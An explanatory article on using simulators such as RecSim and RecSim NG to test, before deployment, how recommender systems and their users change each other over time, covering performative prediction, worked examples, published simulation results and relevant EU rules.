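# Simulation-based testing of long-run feedback effects before deployment

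## Why do ordinary tests miss a system's effects on its own inputs?

Simulation-based testing of feedback effects is a way to estimate, before releasing an AI system, how the system and its users will change each other over weeks or months. The tester writes programs that play users, has the system interact with them repeatedly, and tracks how both change. Most of this work concerns recommender systems, which pick the video, song or product a person sees next. More recently, researchers have used language models to play the users and have begun to test chat assistants this way.

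A video app user who cannot sleep might watch a clip about insomnia to the end. The recommender logs this and offers more clips on sleep, then some on anxiety. The viewer watches several, partly out of interest and partly because they came up next, and after a few weeks opens the app most nights. The company then retrains the recommender on logs that include many such nights, and the new version offers sleep clips sooner and to more people. The European Commission's press release of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes the first half of this loop on TikTok, where the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more the feed recommends similar content. The Commission considers that this repetition can harm mental health when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

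The app's policy is the rule that determines which clip it offers, given what it observes about a viewer. Its input distribution is the mix of viewers, requests and data that reaches it at a given time. The app is in a feedback loop because its outputs change its later inputs, including the data used to retrain it. Drift is a lasting change in the inputs (more late-night sessions, more sleep clips in the log) or in the app's behaviour (the retrained policy offers sleep clips to people who never looked for one).

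A feedback loop can change the data without changing anyone's taste. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, point out that a log of choices reflects both what people prefer and what the recommender showed them, and that the two are hard to separate afterwards. In their simulations, users came to pick more of the same items as one another even though each user's preferences stayed fixed.

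### Loss under the wrong distribution

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem. In its opening example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model rates the applicant as likely to default. The high rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps produce the outcome.

Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Standard machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data, whichever model is running. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ): the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people live with the decisions of model θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of the model on a single case z, meaning how wrong it is there, two averages matter:

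- The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on cases from D(θ), the data that its own deployment produces.
- The *decoupled performative risk* is the average loss of θ on cases from D(φ), where φ is some other model.

A developer who scores a new model on last year's logs is measuring decoupled risk, where φ is the system that ran last year. But the developer needs to know the performative risk. The two are equal if the new model is the same as the old one or if deployment doesn't affect the data. Otherwise they can differ, and the test may rank two candidates in the wrong order.

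In a toy example from the same paper, a coin carries a visible mark X, either +1 or −1, and the model's score for heads is ½ + θX. The true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real signal in the mark and ε is how strongly the score itself affects the coin. When model θ is tested on data produced under model φ, its average squared error is ¼ + θ² − 2θ(μ + εφ). In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2, and the old data come from a time when the deployed model scored every coin at one half (φ = 0).

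| Candidate | Loss on the old data | Loss after its own deployment |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.20 | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| θ = ⅓ | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The model θ = 0.20 performs best on the old data, but once deployed it does worse than θ = ⅓ would have. No amount of old data would have revealed this, because the problem is where the data came from.

The example also shows that putting the loop into the test is not enough, because someone still has to decide which outcomes count. The winning model exaggerates the odds, giving a coin marked +1 an 83% chance of heads when the true chance, after deployment, is 77%. It wins because its exaggeration pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the coin easier to predict. A recommender could likewise earn a low loss by making its viewers more predictable, which the viewers would probably not ask for.

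Retraining does not find the best model either. A model that starts at 0.20 and is repeatedly refitted to the latest data moves to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually settles at 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning the model is the best one for the data it produces, though another model might do better on the data it would produce. Retraining reaches a stable point only under certain conditions, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) has since loosened for a broad class of algorithms.

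The distribution map covers only the changes that the deployed model causes in the video app's data. Exam season or a war also shifts what people watch, and engineers use the wider term concept drift for change from any source. The map also leaves out viewers' history. In the 2020 formulation, the same model deployed at two different times must produce the same data, but someone six months into a habit reacts differently from someone who installed the app yesterday. To represent that difference, a tester has to carry each user's condition forward from one step to the next, as simulators such as RecSim do.

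### Four kinds of test

The developer does not normally know D(θ), so every test uses a substitute for it. The common tests differ in what they allow to change.

| Test | What can react to the new system | What stays fixed | How long it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Nothing | Users, their recorded choices, and what the old system showed them | No time passes |
| Replay | Nothing, though the new system produces fresh outputs | The sequence of recorded inputs | The length of the log |
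| Short A/B test | Real users | Anything that changes more slowly than the test lasts | Typically days or weeks |
| Closed-loop simulation | Simulated users, and the system too if the tester retrains it | The rules by which simulated users choose and change | As long as the tester likes |

In a held-out test, the developer trains the system on part of a log and checks how well it predicts the rest. The recommender in use when the company collected the log influenced what the log contains, because people could choose only among the items they saw. Chaney and colleagues note that the test therefore favours new systems that resemble the old one.

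Replay goes a step further by having the new system generate its own outputs in response to recorded inputs. In a replayed conversation, the new assistant may answer the user's opening question quite differently from its predecessor, but the user's next message is still the one that the old answer prompted.

An A/B test captures feedback between the system and real people, which no other test in the table can do. But a two-week trial will miss habits that take four months to form. If the company trains both versions on pooled logs, data from each version's users also affects the other version, which makes the two harder to compare. The test also exposes people to the effect that the company wanted to know about in advance.

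Closed-loop simulation removes the limits on time and exposure, but it has less connection to real behavior. Ekstrand (2021), in *Multiversal Simulacra*, arranges the options along a spectrum from recorded data to resampled data, synthetic data, and then full simulation with repeated training. Each step gives the researcher more control over conditions but moves further from what people actually did. In full simulation, the users' reactions are whatever the simulator's author wrote or fitted, so a mistake in modeling them looks the same as a finding.

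Ordinary tests miss less than the argument so far might suggest, at least for some questions. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, ran eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They scored each recommender on a fixed dataset, then let it serve simulated users and retrained it at every step on all the ratings so far. In one environment, each recommended item raised the user's liking for its topic and lowered the liking for other topics, and too much of one topic bored the user. Even in that environment, recommenders that ranked items well on the fixed data also tended to earn higher average ratings from the simulated users, although beyond a certain point further gains on the fixed data raised those ratings little.

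This result is evidence that offline tests have some value, but the conditions favoured them. Krauth and colleagues deliberately drew their fixed dataset uniformly at random, so it had none of the bias that an earlier recommender leaves in a company's logs. Their outcome was the average rating of recommended items. A user whose taste has moved towards whatever the system shows will rate those items more highly, so a narrowing of taste can register as success. The offline scores predicted satisfaction with the next item, but the result doesn't show whether they would have predicted a change in the users, which is the question in the case of the viewer who cannot sleep.

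### Three purposes of simulation

Researchers run closed-loop simulations to develop algorithms, to explain a mechanism, or to forecast a particular deployment. These uses need different evidence, and a simulation's success in one is weak support for relying on it in another.

Krauth and colleagues' software, RecLab, is mainly for developers deciding which of several candidate algorithms to take further. The simulated ratings can all be too high, and the simulated months can be unrelated to real ones, as long as the algorithm that does better in the simulator also does better in service.

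Chaney and colleagues used a simulation to show that retraining a recommender on data shaped by its own recommendations is enough, under stated assumptions, to make people's choices more alike. They simulated communities of 100 users with invented tastes and averaged the results over ten communities. These users don't represent a real shop's customers, but the model's simplicity lets a reader see which assumption produces the effect. Ekstrand suggests going further and mapping a response curve, which plots how the outcome changes as an assumption changes. Such a curve is informative even when nobody knows where a real platform lies on it.

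A forecast must specify what will happen to particular users, on a particular service, by a particular date, such as what share of a new teenage user's feed a single theme will fill after twelve weeks. A credible forecast needs calibration to the service's own records and, after release, a comparison with what happened. Ekstrand classes Chaney and colleagues' study as "prospective" simulation, which explores possible future behaviour. That is fair, but showing that an outcome is possible is much weaker than predicting it, and the two are easy to confuse when a simulated graph has time along the bottom.

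### Who needs a forecast

Developers need an answer to this question when they decide whether to release a system, and regulators need one when they judge whether that decision was careful. Two provisions of European Union law are directly relevant to the question.

Article 34(1) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, including the risks from algorithmic systems. They must do this at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The listed risks include both actual and foreseeable harms to fundamental rights. The provision doesn't prescribe a method, so simulation is optional.

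The TikTok case suggests what such an assessment may omit. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, read the company's 2025 risk report and found little about how often similar clips followed a first viewing, whether they became more extreme, or whether the sequence kept people watching. TikTok's main safeguard spaces out clips that break no rule but may do harm in quantity. The report's evidence about the remaining risk was the removal of clips that did break the rules, which doesn't show how well the spacing works. The Commission's finding of a breach is still preliminary. But unlike a held-out test, a closed-loop simulation produces a sequence of recommendations and reactions.

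The duty to assess risks before deployment is also at issue in the Commission's investigation into X over its chatbot Grok, which opened in January 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, the investigation partly concerns whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions and sent the assessment to the Commission before adding them to the platform. On 31 August 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the risk-assessment duty applies to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users.

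Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such loops with suitable mitigation measures (European Commission, *Article 15*). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 15 unchanged but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products already covered by EU safety law.

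Perdomo and colleagues' bank would come under this rule if its model kept learning. It is less clear how the bank could prove compliance, because Article 15(2) leaves methods of measurement to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness. The sentence on feedback loops also applies only to systems that continue to learn, although a model that its maker never updates can still change its users' habits.

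## How does a simulator such as RecSim work?

RecSim, which Google Research released as open-source software in 2019, gives each simulated user a state that carries over from one recommendation to the next and changes with what the user consumes. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a platform for writing simulated environments. The researcher writes the rules for how users behave, and RecSim uses them to simulate the users' interactions with a recommender.

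### The parts of the simulator

RecSim has five parts, and a researcher can replace any one of them while leaving the others alone.

The user model creates users by drawing their features from a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. The recommender can observe some of these features, such as demographics. Others are latent states, such as satisfaction or interest in a topic. The document model creates items the same way ("document" is RecSim's word for anything a system might recommend, such as a video). A video's topic and length are usually visible, while its quality may stay hidden until someone watches it.

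The choice model determines which of the offered items a user picks. The choice can depend on anything about the user, but only on what a person could know about the item before pressing play. The transition model then updates the user's state, and this update can also depend on the item's hidden quality. A user can therefore click on a video with a misleading title and end up less satisfied.

The fifth part is the recommender under test. It receives the visible features and the record of past responses, and returns a slate (a short list of items). RecSim includes a few simple recommenders for comparison, but it is mainly an environment for testing other people's recommenders.

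The rules can be very simple. In one environment that Ie and colleagues describe, a simulated viewer consists only of a set of interests and a time budget, which change with each video watched. Each viewer has a number for every topic, from −1 (no interest at all) to 1 (full interest), and each video has a number from 0 to 1 for how much it is about that topic. To get the viewer's interest in a video, the simulator multiplies the two numbers for each topic and adds up the results. If the viewer from the previous section, who cannot sleep, scores 0.8 for sleep and −0.2 for football, a video entirely about sleep gets 0.8 and one split evenly between the two topics gets 0.3. Watching a video slightly shifts the viewer's interest in its topic. It also uses up part of the time budget, but videos the viewer likes give some of that time back, so they prolong the session.

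### One cycle in six steps

Ie and colleagues divide each interaction into six steps. For the sleepless viewer, they might go as follows.

1. The simulator fetches the viewer's full state from the user model (interest in sleep 0.8, satisfaction 0.6, forty minutes left) and a set of candidate videos from the document model.
2. It passes the candidates and the visible part of the viewer's state to the recommender. Satisfaction stays hidden, though the recommender may try to estimate it from past behaviour.
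3. The recommender applies its policy and returns a slate, perhaps two videos about sleep and a comedy sketch.
4. The simulator gives the slate and the viewer's full state to the choice model.
5. The choice model generates a response. The viewer picks one of the sleep videos and watches nine minutes of it. This step usually involves chance, so the same viewer may respond differently to the same slate in another run.
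6. The simulator sends the response to the user model, which updates the viewer's state by the transition model, and to the recommender, which may update its policy.

Step 6 closes the loop, so the next cycle starts with a changed viewer and possibly a changed recommender.

RecSim measures time in interactions, not days or months. It takes one user through a series of interactions, stops when the user's time runs out or the series reaches a set length, and then draws another user. A researcher who wants to simulate six months has to make further assumptions about how many interactions a month contains and what happens to users between sessions. These assumptions are easy to overlook because a graph of the results doesn't show them.

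### The probability of a trajectory

A run of the simulator produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of slates, choices and observations. Ie and colleagues write its probability as a product of simpler probabilities. With the factors in the order in which events happen, it is:

p(o, c, A) = Σ_z { p(z₀) p(A₀) p(c₀ | A₀, z₀) × ∏ₜ [ p(Dₜ) p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) p(oₜ | zₜ) ] }

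The vertical bar means "given". The three factors before the product sign are the probabilities of the user's starting state, the opening slate and the opening choice. The product then multiplies five factors for every later step t:

- p(Dₜ) is the chance that the document model makes this particular set of items available.
- p(Aₜ | Dₜ, Hₜ₋₁) is the recommender's policy: the chance that it offers slate Aₜ, given the available items and the history Hₜ₋₁ of everything it has observed so far.
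- p(cₜ | Aₜ, zₜ₋₁) is the choice model: the chance that a user in state zₜ₋₁ picks cₜ from that slate.
- p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, cₜ) is the transition model: the chance that the user's state becomes zₜ after seeing the slate and making the choice.
- p(oₜ | zₜ) is the observation model: the chance that a user in the new state gives off the signal oₜ that the recommender receives.

The formula sums over z because the log does not record the user's state. The same log could come from a contented viewer or from a bored one with nothing else to do, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the hidden histories that could have produced it.

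Only the policy factor belongs to the recommender, so a researcher can compare two recommenders by swapping that factor and keeping the others fixed. The simulator therefore substitutes for the distribution map of Perdomo and colleagues, because the other factors determine what data any given policy will produce.

The formula also shows what a RecSim world leaves out. The factor p(Dₜ) does not depend on anything that happened earlier, so video creators do not respond to what gets watched. The user's next state depends only on the previous state, the slate and the choice, so a habit can build up only if the researcher includes a state variable for it.

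The formula also includes only one user. Ie and colleagues assume that the recommender's interactions with one user do not affect any other user's state, though they acknowledge that users do affect one another in practice. A fashion therefore cannot spread from friend to friend in this model. One user's behaviour can still affect another's if the recommender learns from both.

### How a simulated user chooses

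A common choice model, and one that RecSim supplies, is the multinomial logit. Each item i on the slate gets a score vᵢ for its appeal to this user, and the chance of picking it is

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / [exp(v₁) + … + exp(vₖ)]

where k is the number of items on the slate and exp(v) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power v. Suppose a slate contains a sensational clip with a score of 1 and a sober documentary with a score of 0. Then exp(1) is 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the user picks the clip with a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%, and the documentary with a probability of 27%. A researcher can also include "none of these" as an option with its own score.

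Now suppose the recommender adds a near-copy of the clip, also with a score of 1. The probabilities become 42% for each clip and 16% for the documentary. The clips' combined share has risen from 73% to 84%, although the user has been offered essentially nothing new. A real viewer might regard the copies as interchangeable and choose the documentary as often as before. The logit rule can't represent that, because it keeps the ratio between any two items' probabilities fixed whatever else is on the list. In a closed loop, the effect could grow, because the log would contain more choices of sensational clips and a recommender retrained on it might offer still more of them.

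Researchers can use RecSim to check for this kind of dependence by training a recommender on users who follow one choice model and evaluating it on users who follow another. Ie and colleagues report such a check for SlateQ, a method that recommends whole slates and takes later interactions into account. SlateQ outperformed recommenders that optimized only for the immediate response, even when the users' choice model differed from the one it assumed.

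Other comparisons depend more on how the simulated users are set up. In another experiment, users had fixed interests that were hidden from the recommender. One recommender learned by trial and error (tabular Q-learning). A second did not learn about individuals but knew the choice model and the average user's interests. When topic mattered about as much to users as quality, the first recommender got clicks on 8.2% of its recommendations and the second on 9.6%. When topic mattered more, the first got clicks on 20.2% and the second on 17.6%. A developer choosing between the two would need to know how much topic matters to the real service's users.

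### Chocolate and kale

The RecSim environment closest to the problem of slow feedback comes from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019). It has two types of item. "Chocolate" attracts more engagement at first but makes the user less satisfied with the service over time. "Kale" is less attractive at first but gradually raises satisfaction. Satisfied users engage more with everything. The recommender can observe their engagement but not their satisfaction.

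In the original model, satisfaction depends on a running score p. Each kale item adds 1 to the score and each chocolate item subtracts 1. At every step, the model also multiplies the old score by a discount β between 0 and 1, so older experiences count less. Satisfaction is then 1/(1 + exp(−τp)), an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1, with τ setting how sensitive the user is. Mladenov and colleagues made satisfaction change slowly because of evidence from live services. In advertising experiments, it took months for the quality and number of ads to change people's tendency to click, and more varied recommendations on YouTube had similarly gradual effects on engagement.

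A simpler version with invented numbers can be worked by hand. Satisfaction starts at 0.6. A week of chocolate brings engagement of 10 times satisfaction, and a week of kale brings 6 times satisfaction. Each week of chocolate cuts satisfaction by 3%, so after t weeks it is 0.6 × 0.97ᵗ. Each week of kale closes 3% of the gap between satisfaction and 1, so after t weeks it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.97ᵗ. Weekly engagement is therefore 6 × 0.97ᵗ for chocolate and 6 − 2.4 × 0.97ᵗ for kale. The two are equal when 0.97ᵗ = 6/8.4, after about 11 weeks. If both rates are 1%, the same calculation gives about 33 weeks.

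| Weeks elapsed | Chocolate, 3% rate | Kale, 3% rate | Chocolate, 1% rate | Kale, 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.60 | 6.00 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 5.82 | 3.67 | 5.94 | 3.62 |
| 12 | 4.16 | 4.33 | 5.32 | 3.87 |
| 26 | 2.72 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 4.15 |
| 34 | 2.13 | 5.15 | 4.26 | 4.29 |
| 52 | 1.23 | 5.51 | 3.56 | 4.58 |

A company that ran a two-week A/B test in the 3% world would correctly measure total engagement of 11.8 for chocolate and 7.3 for kale over those two weeks. Chocolate would win by 63%, so the company would probably release it.

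In the 1% world, the same test would give 11.9 and 7.2, a lead of 65%. With any realistic amount of noise, the company could not tell from two weeks of data which world it was in. The right decision may depend on this, because over a full year kale produces more total engagement in the 3% world (248 against 159), while chocolate produces more in the 1% world (244 against 214) and would stay ahead indefinitely if the rate were zero.

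So the simulator can calculate what a rate of 3% implies, but somebody has to supply that rate. If they guessed it, the crossing at week 11 is also a guess, no matter how many users were simulated.

The chosen length of the simulation also affects the result. Suppose a recommender in the 3% world must maximise total engagement over 52 weeks and may switch once between the two types. Its best plan is 37 weeks of kale followed by 15 weeks of chocolate, which gives a total engagement of 274, compared with 248 for kale throughout. The kale raises the user's satisfaction, and the chocolate then increases engagement while lowering satisfaction to 0.55, below where it started. The score doesn't include what happens next because the simulation stops there.

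Mladenov and colleagues instead used their environment to find out why recommenders have trouble learning in such conditions. One item changes satisfaction so little that its long-run benefit is hard to detect amid the noise. They had the recommender stick to one type of item for several steps at a time, so that the effects accumulated enough to detect. In simulation, the policies learned this way performed almost as well as policies learned with satisfaction fully observed. This result helps a developer design a learning method even if the simulated rate doesn't match any real person's.

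RecSim's tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) shows how easily an error in the rules can go unnoticed. It scores each item from 0 (pure chocolate) to 1 (pure kale) and explains that chocolate attracts more clicks but lowers satisfaction. In the code, the rules for satisfaction and engagement reverse the scale, while the choice rule uses it as described. The simulated users therefore click most on the items that raise their satisfaction, the opposite of what the text describes, and nothing in the program would flag the error.

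### What RecSim NG added

Google's successor to the platform, *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), is a rebuilt version in which a simulation can contain any number of interacting participants, such as viewers, video makers, advertisers and several recommenders. The researcher defines each type of participant, what it can do, and a "story" that specifies who responds to whom. This removes one limitation of the original formula, the requirement that items arrive from a fixed distribution.

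Their demonstration has 2,000 users, 80 content providers and 400 new items in each of 300 periods. Providers whose items have recently attracted more engagement supply more of the next period's items. One recommender always offers each user the items that best match their interests. Under this policy, providers that do well early, perhaps by luck, come to fill more of the catalogue, and users whose interests lie near the less successful providers find fewer and fewer items that suit them. A second recommender gives a limited boost to items from neglected providers. The demonstration measures users' benefit by how well the items they chose matched their interests. Averaged over 40 runs, users accumulated a benefit of 161 under the second recommender and 131 under the first. Larger boosts produced less benefit than the limited one because users began to receive items too far from their interests.

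The users' tastes never change in this experiment, so all of the feedback comes through changes in the supply of content. A simulator with one user and an independent catalogue could not have shown this effect. But the size of the gain depends on the rule linking past engagement to future output, which the researchers chose for illustration.

Researchers can also use RecSim NG to estimate a simulator's parameters from data. It can calculate how probable a recorded trajectory would be under the simulator's rules, and how a small change in a parameter would affect that probability. A fitting program can then adjust the parameters step by step until the recorded behaviour is as probable as possible. In principle, this could replace the guessed 3% with an estimate. The log would have to cover a long enough period, because two weeks of noisy engagement data would be about as probable at 1% as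 at 3%.

The same machinery can infer latent states, which *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) describes as running the model "in reverse". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that satisfied users ignore an entire slate 20% of the time and dissatisfied users 60% of the time, and a given user is equally likely to be either. After one ignored slate, the probability that the user is dissatisfied rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. After a second, it rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04), or 90%. RecSim NG does this kind of calculation for states with many dimensions, where it has to approximate the answer by sampling.

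Mladenov, Hsu and their co-authors tested the method on data from one simulated population, and the fitting program correctly recovered each user's hidden interests and sensitivity to changes in quality. But the data came from another RecSim NG model, and the researchers let the program observe satisfaction directly. The experiment therefore shows that the fitting works when people behave according to the assumed rules. With real users, a program will still find the best-fitting values even if the rules are wrong, and the quantity labelled "satisfaction" will be whatever hidden quantity makes the clicks most probable.

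### What the developers said it was not for

Ie and colleagues wanted RecSim environments to isolate particular aspects of user behaviour, so that researchers could develop and compare algorithms under controlled conditions and find flawed assumptions before running live experiments. They write that they did not aim for a "perfect" simulator and did not expect anyone to deploy policies learned in simulation on live systems. They also advise against using the bundled environments as benchmarks, except for research on the specific phenomena those environments represent.

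Google's announcement left slightly more room for transfer from simulation to reality. In *RecSim*, Mladenov and Hsu (2019) call high-fidelity simulation of all user behaviour "not an explicit goal", but expect that the platform might support such transfer in certain cases. The 2021 RecSim NG paper is somewhat more ambitious. It still treats simulation mainly as a way to explore and compare recommenders, but adds that the platform may be useful for generating training data for live ones. In a post from the same year, Mladenov and Hsu say that a simulator must be calibrated to observed data to be accurate enough to close the sim-to-real gap.

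Using RecSim to forecast what a particular release will do to its users therefore goes beyond what it was built for. Such a forecast is still possible, since the software will run any rules a researcher gives it, including well-calibrated ones. But the forecaster would have to supply evidence for the transition model, and RecSim's reputation as a research tool is not such evidence. Stavinova, Grigorievskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data-Based Simulators for Recommender Systems*, surveyed the field up to the end of 2021 and concluded that the lack of methodological standards often made it impossible to learn how to validate such models properly.

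### Maintenance and successors

Neither platform shows signs of active development. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, RecSim's repository last changed on 3 January 2022 and RecSim NG's on 26 April 2022. Google had not formally archived either one as of these records, which date from autumn 2025. The installation notes on Ecosyste.ms' *RecSim* page require TensorFlow 1.15, the last release in a long-superseded series of Google's machine-learning library, so anyone starting a new project on RecSim would first have to get old software running.

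Researchers still cite and borrow from RecSim. *FedSlate* (2024) reuses the chocolate-and-kale scenario, and *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) introduces SMORES, a simulator inspired by RecSim in which simulated consumers choose between competing recommenders as well as between items. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) uses SMORES to study what happens when people can move their profiles between recommenders. Another open-source simulator, from *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on the simulated customers' purchases.

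Much recent work aims to make simulated users more realistic. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) criticises RecSim for its limited fidelity and simulates users with language models that are shown film posters. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) groups RecSim with the "traditional" simulators, which reproduce clicks and purchases but reveal little about how people make decisions.

KuaiSim, a simulator built from the logs of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, is now commonly used to test recommenders that learn by trial and error. Both *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) use it. Even with recorded behaviour, researchers still have to guess at slower changes. The first paper models how users tire with a hand-written rule that lowers a user's maximum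 number of remaining interactions by one each time the recommender offers items from the same category in consecutive lists.

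## What have simulations of feedback loops predicted?

Most published simulations predict that a feedback loop will narrow something, such as the range of items people buy or the set of neighbourhoods police patrol. In nearly every case, the prediction depends mostly on one or two of the simulation's rules about how people react. Studies from before 2025 matter mainly for the mechanisms they identified. Several newer simulators start from real records.

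### Choices that grow more alike

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one. Users knew on average 98% of an item's value to them, but the simulator multiplied their estimate of that value by n^−0.8 for an item in place n of the recommended list. An item in tenth place kept only 16% of its estimated value, so a user would pick it over the top item only if they liked it more than six times as much.

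A recommender that retrains on these choices mistakes some of the list's order for taste and builds it into the next list.

Chaney and colleagues ran two versions of the simulation to see how much retraining matters. In one, the system offered the newest items in random order for 50 rounds, trained once on the resulting choices, and then made recommendations for 50 more rounds. In the other, the random phase lasted ten rounds and the system retrained in each of the remaining 90. They measured homogenisation by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. Two users who have each picked ten items, four of them in common, score 4/16, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers subtracted the score that the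 same users would get from a recommender with perfect knowledge of their tastes.

When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above this ideal level and then fell back to it. When they were retrained every round, the overlap rose above the ideal for every recommender except one that made random suggestions, and it kept rising without a matching gain for users. Users whose choices overlapped most with their neighbour's tended to get the least value from what they picked.

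Poorer starting data may explain some of the difference, because the retrained systems started from ten rounds of choices that no trained recommender had shaped, while the others started from 50. Chaney and colleagues report that the result held under other rules for list position. Other researchers have since tried to replicate it.

Later simulators replaced the invented tastes with records of what people bought or played. In October 2025, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* reported that the loop made each Amazon shopper's purchases more varied while concentrating total sales on fewer products. Four months later, in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, largely the same team (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) called the gain in individual variety illusory.

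Their new study covers 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. The researchers used six months of records to train and check eight recommenders, then simulated two years, retraining the recommenders at the end of every month. An adoption rate sets how often a simulated user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items. The rest of the time, the user picks from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are new to the user.

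Barlacchi and colleagues measure individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes each of their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. A listener who plays three artists four times each scores 0, while a listener who plays one artist ten times and two others once each scores 0.5. The coefficient doesn't measure how many artists someone plays, so a listener who plays only two artists, six times each, also scores 0.

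At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners with a higher adoption rate had much more even listening habits, and Amazon shoppers showed the same pattern more weakly for most recommenders. But the average coefficient rose month after month at all adoption rates, which means that individual diversity fell.

One of those adoption rates was zero, meaning nobody followed a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be what reduces diversity in that case. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people their past favourites. The recommender's effect is the difference in results between adoption rates at the same date, and on Last.fm consumption was clearly more even at higher adoption rates. On this evidence, the 2025 reading seems to describe the recommender's effect more accurately than the 2026 one.

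The concentration of total sales on Amazon is a firmer result. With SpectralCF, one of the eight recommenders, the Gini coefficient of sales across products was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. With the same recommender, the most popular item, coffee, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while one less popular item lost 86% of its sales. Three recommenders also more than doubled the average Jaccard index between pairs of shoppers. On Last.fm, it rose by at most 15%, probably because the listeners had far more artists to choose from and started with little overlap. So a prediction of homogenisation for one service may not hold for another, even if both use the same algorithm.

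### Blind viewers and choosy ones

Automated audits of YouTube, in which programs watch what the site recommends, have found that following the recommendations leads to increasingly extreme videos. But studies of real people's browsing have found that most viewers of extreme videos arrive by other routes, such as links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulator in which both findings are true.

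The simulation has 600 users, spread across the political spectrum, and 600 videos in five topics from far left to far right. More extreme topics appeal to fewer users. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar viewing histories and offers 20 videos based on what those ten watched. The researchers then changed only the choice model. Blind users picked from the 20 at random, as the audit programs do, while choosy users picked each video with a probability proportional to its appeal to them.

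Among blind users who started with one far-right video, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. Far-right videos made up 75 of the catalogue's 600 videos, or 12.5%, so even for blind users the final share of far-right recommendations was only moderately higher than the catalogue's share. On average, choosy users picked extreme videos less often than they would have when choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

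An example with invented numbers shows why the choice model matters so much. Suppose four of the 20 recommended videos are far-right, and a centrist finds each of the other 16 ten times as appealing. A blind user, who picks at random, chooses a far-right video 20% of the time. The centrist chooses one with probability 4/(160 + 4), or 2.4%. The centrist's history then contains few far-right videos, which gives the recommender little basis for recommending more of them to this user or similar ones.

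Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the model with a single set of parameters and compare their result to an "existence proof" that at least one simple model can produce both findings. "Extreme" in the model just means niche, and they note that Japanese carpentry might behave the same way. The result is a good reason to distrust audits by blind programs as evidence of what real viewers watch. It is weaker evidence against radicalisation because the simulated users' tastes never change, so the model cannot include a viewer whose views gradually become extreme because of the feed.

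### Forecasting a change of taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted developers to be able to estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. Earlier simulators relied on a hand-written model of how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues instead trained a neural network on logs to learn this, although they still had to assume a choice model that links preferences to clicks.

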